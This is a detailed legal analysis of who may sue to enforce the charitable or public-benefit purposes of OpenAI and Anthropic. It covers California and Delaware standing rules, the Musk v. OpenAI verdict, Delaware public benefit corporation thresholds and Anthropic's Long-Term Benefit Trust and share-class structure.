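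California's Supreme Court unanimously held in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023) that a charity's director who sues needs to hold a seat only on the day the case begins. The court noted that the charity statutes let a director "bring an action", while the statute on stockholders' suits covers actions "instituted or maintained". If plaintiffs also had to keep their seats, accused directors could end a case by removing the plaintiff. The attorney general supported Turner and told the court that he could not "work alone". California had more than 110,000 registered charities at the time, with over $850 billion in assets.

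If California's rules apply to the OpenAI Foundation, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, could sue the other nine. They would have to file while still directors, but could then continue the case even if the nine removed them. Three of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 left the board within days, after which they could no longer have started a case as directors. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, would also let former directors sue if they lost their seats for trying to stop the harm.

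### California's list of plaintiffs

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust:

- the charity, or a member suing on its behalf;
- an officer of the charity;
- a director of the charity;
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets;
- the attorney general, or a relator.

The statutes that this list replaced in 1980 mentioned only the attorney general. But a "member" is someone with formal rights in the charity's organisation, so paying for ChatGPT every month does not make a person a member.

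To sue a charity over a gift, most donors have to rely on a retained interest in the property or a written agreement that lets them enforce the gift's terms. Suppose Ruth gives the town's relief society a house on the condition that it returns to her family if the society stops sheltering the poor there. Her family has a reversionary interest and can sue. If she gives the house outright and the society later turns it into offices, she has no interest in the property and would need a written agreement to sue.

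Some states give donors more power to sue. New Hampshire's trust code lets a person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but that right does not necessarily extend to the donor's heirs. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court refused to let a donor's estate intervene in a case about changing the use of a bequest, according to Nonprofit Issues (2023).

Anyone can ask to become a relator, a private person whom the attorney general permits to sue in the state's name. According to Guerrero, the applicant must send the application to the proposed defendant, who has 15 days to object. A successful applicant must pay all the case's costs and provide guarantors for them. The attorney general can rewrite the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage. It is unclear whether a winning relator can recover legal fees, and relators apparently cannot ask a court to remove a director.

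A group as small as Encode would struggle to accept those terms without a wealthy backer. The process helps a private plaintiff whose case the attorney general supports but lacks the staff to bring, but not one who disagrees with the attorney general.

### Plaintiffs with a special interest

Courts have also let some private persons who are not on any such list sue if they have a distinct stake in a charity, which is called special-interest standing. Midpage's summary of *Turner v. Victoria* cites a 1971 California decision that allowed such standing and a 1987 decision that required the interest to be "special and definite". In *Hooker*, elderly poor women eligible to live in a charity's home could challenge a major change in how its trustees ran the charity. They were a small, identifiable group, and the change affected them far more than other people in Washington.

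Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd surveyed such cases in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector* (1993) and found that courts consider five factors:

1. how extraordinary the challenged acts and the requested remedies are;
2. whether there are signs of bad faith;
3. whether the attorney general is available and effective;
4. who the charity benefits, and how they are related to it;
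5. whether it is socially desirable to let the plaintiff sue.

New Hampshire adopted this test in 2019, and its judges weigh the factors against one another. The American Law Institute has approved a stricter version with five similar factors, and a plaintiff must satisfy all of them.

The plaintiff in the New Hampshire case lost even under the flexible version. Mary Baker Eddy, the founder of Christian Science, had left money in trust to repair the church's main building in Boston and to spread the religion. An Australian branch church wanted to contest the trustees' accounts. All the trustees were also directors of the Boston church, and the trust had lent that church $5 million for a failed television venture. The state's charity regulator wrote that the trustees had "embedded conflicting fiduciary obligations", but he argued that a private suit was unnecessary because he was already reviewing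 their decisions. The trial court found that none of the five factors favored the Australian church, and the state Supreme Court upheld the result. The nine OpenAI Foundation directors who also direct OpenAI Group have a similar conflict, and this case suggests that such a conflict does not by itself give an outsider standing.

### A user, a safety charity and a former employee

Suppose the Foundation's board votes to give up its Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. A ChatGPT user, an AI safety charity and a former OpenAI employee each want to sue.

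The first factor would favor all the plaintiffs, because giving up control of the company, unlike releasing a new model, is extraordinary. The third would count against them as long as the attorneys general were active. The Foundation would have to notify Bonta before making the change, and his office and Delaware's were already investigating OpenAI in 2026. The plaintiffs would have a better argument if both attorneys general ignored the vote, but a judge might be reluctant to let a private person reopen the matter if they had studied and approved it.

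The user would almost certainly lose on the fourth factor. She is a customer of OpenAI Group, and her interest in AI turning out well is the same as everyone else's. If she could sue, so could hundreds of millions of others. Nonprofit Issues reports that even alumni of Howard University, who had much closer ties to the institution, had no standing to complain that it had violated its bylaws. The user could sue if ChatGPT had harmed her personally, but she would be enforcing her own rights, not the charity's purpose.

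The safety charity does better on the fifth factor because it has expertise, would gain no money from winning, and is one of few such organisations. But concern for a cause does not make an organisation a beneficiary of a charity. Missouri's Supreme Court, which Donovan cites, has required "a clear, identifiable, and present claim" to benefits from the trust. The safety charity has no such claim because the OpenAI Foundation owes it nothing. If the Foundation had promised it a grant, the safety charity could probably enforce that promise, but not the Foundation's whole mission.

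The former employee may have the best evidence. If she saw messages in which investors offered the directors something for their votes, she could show bad faith, which the other two would have to guess at. Traynor's point that insiders learn of a breach first partly applies to her too. But she never had a duty to manage the charity, and OpenAI's mission does not single out its employees for any benefit. If she kept her OpenAI shares, she might also profit from the change. She would probably lose her suit too, though less certainly than the user. She could do more by taking the messages to an attorney general, or to a Foundation director willing to sue.

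Under the American Law Institute's version, all three would fail on the third factor alone while the attorneys general were doing their job.

### Delaware's narrower rule

Delaware has no equivalent of section 5142 and leaves enforcement of charitable purposes mainly to its attorney general. But Traynor lists a Delaware decision, *Cannon v. Stephens*, among those that give some support to suits by trustees or people with a special interest.

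Directors are in a weaker position in Delaware than in California. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a director of an ordinary company cannot sue on its behalf merely as a director, partly because stockholders can. A charity has no stockholders, so Kolter or Christiano could argue that this reasoning does not apply to them. They would have to win that argument before a judge considered OpenAI's conduct.

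The differences between the two states' rules matter because the Foundation's directors owe their duties under Delaware law, and California wrote section 5142 as part of a code for its own charities. OpenAI accepted Bonta's authority in the October 2025 memorandum but made no such concession to private plaintiffs. It could therefore ask a court to apply the narrower rule.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August, according to the Wikipedia article *Musk v. Altman*. The defendants included OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and, later, Microsoft. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He said he had given the money for a charitable purpose and that OpenAI had used it to build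 a business that enriched insiders.

#### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial, which normally requires a plaintiff to show that they are likely to win. She refused on 4 March 2025 because it was still "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called his emails with OpenAI's founders "highly suggestive" but insufficient. Other evidence implied that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. The journalist Garrison Lovely also notes in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* that no contract or gift agreement recorded any restrictions.

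Musk's right to sue, like much of his case, depended on whether a trust existed, which was uncertain. Fortune (2025) explained that without a trust he would have no standing to challenge the restructuring. He would be in the same position as Ruth after she gave away her house without conditions.

The judge was more sympathetic to Musk on the other issues. She wrote that if the donations had created a trust and it was breached, the balance of equities (the comparison of what each side would suffer) would "certainly tip" towards him. She also offered an early trial of the core claims because of the public interest. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor of law at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the decision was really a win for Musk. Lovely concluded that she would have granted the injunction if Musk had clearly had standing. This is a little overstated, since Musk would still have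 had to show that a breach was likely. But the ruling must have interested the attorneys general, who could sue without having donated. Two months later, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

#### What went to trial

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the judge to decide four of the remaining claims without a trial, including the charitable trust claim (OpenAI, 2025). She refused to dismiss that claim. The evidence was unclear, but Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would stay a nonprofit. OpenAI also argued that he had no standing because he had donated through an intermediary. She rejected this argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Her ruling meant that a donor does not necessarily lose the right to sue by giving indirectly, as wealthy donors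 often do.

The restructuring closed that October, so Musk now wanted the court to undo it. According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. The trial covered breach of trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else), and Microsoft's alleged part in the breach.

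OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The second point was a better answer to the charge of looting than to the charge that OpenAI had abandoned its purpose, as was also true of OpenAI's reply to the coalition's petition.

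#### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have decided differently, but she adopted the verdict the same day. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying the evidence supported the verdict so strongly that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

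A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 as the cut-off for the remaining claim, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, the finding was that he "knew, or reasonably should have known" years before he sued.

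| Question | Position after the verdict |
|---|---|
| Did Musk sue in time? | No, on any of the claims at trial |
| Did giving through an intermediary cost him standing? | No, by the judge's ruling before the trial |
| Did his donations create a charitable trust? | Undecided |
| Did OpenAI breach such a trust? | Undecided |
| Was the 2025 restructuring lawful? | Undecided by any court; neither attorney general opposed it |

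Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Although time limits are part of the law and Musk's lawyers knew them, his account of what the verdict settled is more accurate. The jury did not have to decide his motives, and someone who sues late and for selfish reasons can still be right about a breach.

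The verdict does not stop the attorneys general from bringing their own suits, because they were not parties to Musk's. The financial analyst Dan Ives said the verdict took "a worst-case scenario off the table", but that applies only to Musk's suit and is subject to an appeal.

#### The appeal

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. Fortune reports that the judge suggested Musk would have difficulty, because when he should have known that OpenAI had changed is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis from the University of Western Australia, predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood the change. Winning on that point would probably give Musk only another chance to prove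 his claims.

Reports of an appeal can be confusing because Musk's company xAI has a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI. IBTimes Australia reported in the summer of 2026 that xAI had appealed that case to the Ninth Circuit. On the charity case, it reported only that Musk had promised to appeal.

### What a time limit means for a public that learns late

Time limits exist because witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people make plans that rely on old decisions, as OpenAI's investors had done.

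The time limit for suing can start later if a plaintiff could not reasonably have known about the breach. This could help outsiders, who learn about most decisions long after insiders do, but they usually have no standing to sue. The people who do are mostly directors, officers and major donors, whom a court will expect to have noticed the breach early.

Suppose the Foundation's directors commit a breach in March 2027 and the documents leak in 2031. A director who saw the documents at the time would have had to sue by March 2030. A donor with a contractual interest who learned of the breach only through the leak might have until 2034. Members of the public could not sue, whenever they learned of the breach.

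A gradual change makes it harder to know when to sue. When OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it said that the charity was still in control, so anyone who sued then would have been told that the charity had lost nothing. By the time the loss seemed obvious, a plaintiff could be told, as Musk was, that the warning signs had been public for years. However, new breaches generally start new limitations periods, so the verdict does not protect OpenAI's future decisions.

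The California attorney general's ten-year deadline is the public's best protection against a case being barred because it was filed too late. Bonta's office could sue until 2029 over the 2019 transfer of assets to the subsidiary, and until October 2035 over a breach in the restructuring, though the memorandum would complicate the latter case. The office can also use information disclosed at Musk's trial, including the list of Altman's holdings.

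## Stockholders as enforcers of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are businesses, so a private plaintiff must own stock in either company to hold it to its public purpose. Anthropic's listing made this much cheaper, because a group with about $2 million of its shares can now sue the directors for poorly balancing the company's public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Such a suit would probably fail, because the statute that requires this balancing also protects most directors who do it poorly.

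### To whom directors owe the balancing duty

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires a public benefit corporation's board to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of affected people and the stated public benefit.

Under section 365(b), most of the people who stand to gain from this balancing duty cannot sue to enforce it. A director owes no duty to a person because of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct materially affects them. Anthropic's stated benefit is for all of humanity, so everyone has an interest in it, but no one can sue over the balancing on that basis. A translator who loses her job to Claude is materially affected by the company's conduct, but that doesn't let her sue over the balancing either.

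The directors owe fiduciary duties to "stockholders and the corporation". Stockholders can enforce the duties owed to them, and can bring a derivative suit over those owed to the corporation. They are therefore the only private parties who can enforce a duty meant partly to benefit other people, and they can also choose not to enforce it.

### The ownership threshold

A stockholder in an ordinary Delaware company can bring a derivative suit with a single share because the law sets no minimum holding, according to Open Casebook. For suits over a PBC's balancing, Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, individually or collectively. If the company has shares on a national stock exchange, they need "the lesser of such percentage" or stock worth at least $2 million. Practical Law also interprets this, in *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), as letting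 plaintiffs in a listed company use whichever test is easier. The $2 million test is easier for any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Amazon's roughly 1.92 billion Anthropic shares are 14.7% of the total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, so the company has about 13 billion shares. Before the listing, plaintiffs would have needed to hold 2% of the shares. That is now some 261 million shares, worth nearly $22 billion at the offer price of $83. Since the listing, a $2 million stake is enough, which at the same price is 24,097 shares, or about one in every 540,000.

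These figures assume that Anthropic's certificate and bylaws add no further conditions. Delaware lets a company require, for example, that stockholders bring such claims in the state's own courts.

The number of shares needed also depends on the stock price on the day the plaintiffs sue. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that the stock closed its first day at about $97.17. At that price, 20,583 shares would be enough. If a scandal then cut the price to $41.50, half the offer price, plaintiffs would need 48,193. A group that only just qualified before the scandal would therefore hold too few shares when it had the most reason to sue.

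Derivative plaintiffs must also have owned stock at the time of the decision they challenge, so someone who first bought shares at the listing could not bring a derivative suit over a model that Anthropic released in October. They must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors (four of Anthropic's seven) could not consider the request impartially.

### OpenAI Group and its Foundation

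Stockholders suing OpenAI Group must own the full 2% of its shares, because the company is unlisted. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, which would make a 2% stake worth $25 billion. Very few investors own that much, and they could usually raise a complaint with the directors privately. OpenAI may list as early as 2027, and the threshold would then fall to $2 million worth of shares.

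The OpenAI Foundation could probably sue under section 367. It held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed, thirteen times the minimum, and nothing in the section excludes a charity. But the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors, which is quicker than suing them. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have to approve a suit against themselves. Litigation would be more useful to a future Foundation board that wanted to challenge its predecessors' decisions.

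An attorney general owns no stock, so cannot use section 367. But Kathy Jennings or Rob Bonta could argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the charity by failing to use its rights as a stockholder.

### Whether the public could pool shares

The words "individually or collectively" allow small stockholders to combine their holdings. At the offer price, 24,097 people with one share each would qualify. This is easier than crowdfunding a lawsuit, because the stockholders can sell their shares later. They would still have to pay lawyers, and to bring a derivative suit they would need to have bought their shares before the breach.

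Former employees are more likely plaintiffs. According to The Paypers, the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Two of them with $1 million of stock each could together meet the threshold, although unexercised options would not count. They may have held their shares for years, and they know how the company makes decisions. A former OpenAI employee with similar knowledge would probably lack standing to enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose.

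A competitor could also easily buy $2 million of stock. But judges can reject a derivative plaintiff whose outside interests conflict with those of other stockholders, so they might reject a competitor. Campaigners would face the same objection if they openly wanted to slow the company down at the stockholders' expense.

Large funds sometimes have a financial reason to side with the public. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of Anthropic and 1% of every other listed company. Anthropic releases a model that adds $5 billion to its value, but criminals use the model for cyberattacks that cost the other companies $80 billion. The fund gains $50 million on its Anthropic shares and loses $800 million on the rest, so it would have preferred Anthropic to wait. However, a fund has no such incentive when a model harms people's health or privacy without affecting share prices.

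### The first decision on the balancing duty

Delaware created public benefit corporations (PBCs) in 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled on their directors' duties on 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

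MPower needed money, so its board formed a committee of independent directors to negotiate with two existing investors, one of which had two representatives on the board. The resulting $20 million rescue raised the two investors' combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to Morris Nichols' *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026). Everyone else's fell from about 75% to 15%. A stockholder who had owned 8% would have been left with about 1.6%, too little to bring a balancing claim alone against an unlisted company.

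Current and former stockholders sued the committee's members, mainly because they thought the committee had not searched properly for a better offer. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, the *Revlon* decision of 1986 requires its directors to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this cannot be the only goal of a PBC's directors, because they must also consider the public benefit and the people affected.

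Cook then dismissed the suit under section 365(b). That provision treats directors as having met their duties if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". He read the last condition as ruling out only corporate waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no sensible person would accept it. The plaintiffs had effectively conceded that the committee was independent, according to the law firm Akerman. They also objected to the price but did not challenge how the committee balanced all three interests.

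Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that Cook left open whether courts might examine a PBC's sale of control more strictly in a future case. Simmerman and colleagues add that Cook suggested this committee's process would have passed such a test. Many of the published accounts come from lawyers who advise companies, and Morris Nichols represented one of the investors that won. It is therefore unsurprising that they are confident directors now have broad protection, but their view fits the statute's wording.

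The plaintiffs in this case wanted more for stockholders, so Cook did not have to decide what happens when directors favor profit too much.

### Proving that directors chose profit over safety

Suppose again that a new model needs three more months of safety tests and that waiting would cost $5 billion, but this time Anthropic's directors release it early. Stockholders with enough shares to sue would have to show that the decision fails at least one of the conditions in section 365(b).

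Stockholders would have a real chance of winning if management had kept the test results from the board and the directors had not asked about them, because the decision might then have been uninformed. Their argument would be much weaker if the minutes showed that the directors had read the results and discussed them for two hours. The law firm Akerman advises PBC boards to record in their minutes how they weighed each interest, but plaintiffs might struggle to tell whether such a record reflects a serious discussion or a lawyer's template.

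It would also be difficult to argue that the directors had a personal interest. Daniela Amodei, who chairs Anthropic's board, has about 241 million shares, including some options, according to Financial Express. They were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 1% rise in the stock would gain her about $200 million. But under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing stockholders' financial interests with other interests, unless the same ownership would create a conflict in an ordinary company.

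This rule makes sense for an ordinary company, where owning stock gives a director the same financial interest as the stockholders she serves. In a PBC, owning stock gives her a reason to favor one of the three interests she must balance. The plaintiffs would still need to show more than stock ownership, such as a director's private investment in a customer that was waiting for the model.

Stockholders could also argue that no sensible person would have approved the release. That argument would almost certainly fail if a competitor had released a similar model after similar tests. Even if the stockholders won, the directors would probably not have to pay damages. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for the rules on directors' liability, unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the certificate of incorporation says otherwise. Companies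 can therefore protect directors from having to pay damages personally for that failure.

### Why stockholders rarely sue

The 2% threshold prevents small stockholders in unlisted PBCs from suing, and the financial incentives would discourage many people who can meet it. Suppose an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock sues to delay the model, and the delay lowers the company's value by $5 billion. Winning would cost the investor about $9,200 plus legal fees, while the rest of humanity would benefit from the tests for free.

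Lawyers have little reason to finance such a suit, because delaying a release produces no money to pay their fee. Delaware judges can award fees for other benefits to a company, but the lawyers would have to persuade them that the delay benefited this company despite $5 billion in lost sales.

Amazon and Google own the most stock in Anthropic. Their shares carry no votes, but they can still sue because section 367 bases the right to sue on share ownership rather than voting power. However, both also sell computing capacity to Anthropic, so they profit from its growth as suppliers as well as stockholders and are unlikely to sue to slow it down.

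Investors who dislike a company's mission also have less reason to sue, because they can sell their shares or try to change the company's form. Cooley (2026) explains that in 2020 Delaware removed the supermajority vote it had required for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. A lack of litigation therefore does not show that directors have balanced competing interests well. It also does not show that they have ignored their duty, since a board may change course after a private complaint.

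### Permission to forgo profit

Company lawyers can reasonably answer that PBC status is mainly meant to let directors do something that might otherwise get them sued, rather than to help stockholders sue. According to Cooley, directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as this also serves stockholders financially. Yosifon (2026), in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, describes the same rule as firmly settled law.

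Ordinary directors can often get around this rule by saying that a costly decision will pay off eventually, but courts do not always accept this argument. In 2008 eBay, a minority stockholder in the classified advertising site craigslist, challenged a plan by craigslist's founders that made it harder for eBay to increase its stake. The founders said they were protecting craigslist's culture of community service. The Court of Chancery cancelled the plan in 2010 because directors of a for-profit company could not defend that culture at the stockholders' expense. The founders would have had a much better defense if craigslist had been a PBC with community service as its stated benefit.

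Anthropic has told investors that it may use this freedom. Its draft prospectus warned of decisions that might conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The reference to long-term interests matters because an ordinary board could defend a short-term loss but would struggle to defend a permanent one. On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor who bought after these statements would find it hard to claim that a delay was unexpected.

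Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that PBC status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Anthropic nevertheless priced its shares above the expected range of $70 to $78, and they rose on the first day. Investors may have thought caution would be good for business, or they may not have expected the directors to give up much profit. The share price does not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the stock would have sold for without PBC status.

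### The form as a shield

The argument against the public benefit form is that it frees directors from stockholders without making them answerable to anyone else. In an ordinary company, investors can at least judge a decision by the price they received. MPower's directors could answer that they also had to consider the public benefit, but no student borrower could have sued them for neglecting it. A board could use the same defense for a decision that helped neither investors nor the public, such as rejecting a takeover so that its members could keep their seats. Stockholders could still sue if they could prove that motive, because the decision would then not be disinterested.

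The directors' legal protection applies only to decisions that involve balancing, and section 367 sets no minimum shareholding for other claims. If directors awarded themselves a secret payment, a stockholder with one share could bring an ordinary derivative suit. Private enforcement therefore works best against self-dealing, which is also illegal in companies with no public purpose.

The permission most helps directors who already want to put safety first. At Anthropic, such directors could delay the model for three months and lose $5 billion with little fear of a stockholder suit. But section 365(b) would protect directors who released it early in much the same way, as long as they were informed and disinterested. The company's decision therefore depends far more on who chooses its directors than on stockholders' ability to sue.

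## Who controls and can enforce Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, so it has far more power over the company's public purpose than a stockholder who sues. The public does not choose and cannot dismiss the five trustees who run it, and the people who can overrule them are Anthropic's founders and employees.

### The design of 2023

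In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that elects directors to look after the company's purpose rather than an investment. Anthropic had in mind rare and extreme decisions, such as whether to check a future model for catastrophic risks, or protect it from theft by a hostile state, before trying to be first to market. It did not expect the trustees to take part in everyday business.

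Three lawyers who helped design the trust explained its mechanics for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It would gain a second seat and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust would have a majority within four years.

Anthropic must also tell the trustees in advance about certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which examined the certificate of incorporation in force shortly before the listing, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The trustees can also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly exceed the benefit to the trust.

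Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions. It can probably do so only through the directors it elects, because a right to be notified of decisions does not let it block them.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Jason Matheny ran the research organisation RAND, and Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson ran charities. The fifth was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the trust did not immediately replace either of them.

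Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. A trustee who neglects the work therefore faces a vote by colleagues every year. But only trustees vote, so a group that had become too close to the company, or too hostile to it, could keep re-electing itself.

Recent appointees to the trust have had long public careers. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. It has also announced that it appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Cuéllar and Bernanke have experience making unpopular decisions, which trustees may need more than technical skill. But they would have to rely on experts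 to judge whether Anthropic tested a model properly, and many of the people who know its models best work for the company.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds one of the board seats the trust fills. Financial Express reports that he has 9,410 Anthropic shares, worth about $781,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. His own shares are unlikely to sway someone of his wealth, but the trust was supposed to give directors an incentive other than the share price.

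### Founder LLC and the five classes of shares

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus set out a new structure for the listed company, with five classes of stock that separate voting rights from financial rights. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Zvi both describe the five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, one vote a share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
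| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A narrow set of matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | General matters, always 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |

Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and according to The Straits Times a majority of them directs how the LLC votes its share. Four of the seven founders can therefore cast the full 50.1% even if the other three disagree. Each founder's personal shares carry another 1.6% of the total vote, so if all seven agree they have about 61.3%, and all other Class A holders together have 38.7%.

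When the founders vote together, they win any vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The prospectus justifies this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well be, but the trust was meant to provide a check that did not depend on trusting Anthropic's leaders.

### How the trust could stop a release

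Suppose again that a new model needs three more months of safety tests and that waiting would cost $5 billion. Anthropic's board decides to release it now, and the trustees want to prevent this. They would have to proceed as follows:

1. The trustees find out about the plan, either because the company has to notify them or because they ask.
2. They remove the three directors whom the trust elects alone, and replace them with people who favor delay.
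3. They try to replace the seventh director, whom the trust nominates. For this they need the consent of the board's nominating committee.
4. The new board votes on the release.

If the committee refuses, the seventh director stays. If the three directors elected by stockholders then vote for release and the trust's three new directors vote against it, the seventh decides. The trust firmly controls only three of the seven votes, although it nominated a fourth director who may share its view.

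*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by The Standard, explains why the founders are likely to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects such a committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. This lets her help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

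The trustees can also lose their majority by leaving a seat empty. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found that the trust still had not replaced him in early October. That left three directors on each side. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the founders' side could have won an evenly split vote. Nothing suggests that such a vote took place, but the trust ought to fill vacancies promptly because appointing directors is its main power.

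The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to change the directors first, and the new board would then have to decide to dismiss him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it could not. The extra steps make a sudden dismissal less likely, and they also give founders, investors and employees time to organise against one.

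### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers did not want a handful of trustees to have the last word over an untried arrangement. Their 2023 account gives three ways to change its powers:

- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained its majority on the board;
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

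Anthropic called the last of these a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

In 2024, critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that Anthropic had not disclosed the size of this supermajority. Without the figure, nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust had real power. If 60% of the votes were enough, for instance, a few large investors might have been able to abolish it, whereas a 95% threshold would have made this nearly impossible.

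In Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Any means of bypassing the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret on 7 October 2026.

Anthropic published its filing less than three weeks later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the filing's 33 exhibits. Their publication met the critics' complaint about secrecy, at least for those two documents, more than three years after Anthropic announced the trust.

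According to the prospectus, Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. This largely removes the fear that they could overturn the trust to protect their investments. Other outside investors could not reach a majority without some of the founders, if votes on the trust carried the same weights as votes on general matters.

But the override has survived. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E votes seem to exist largely for such decisions. Employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This is a thoughtful rule, because those who have pledged more have less of their own money at stake. They still have a reason to care about the share price, since a higher price means more money for the charities they chose.

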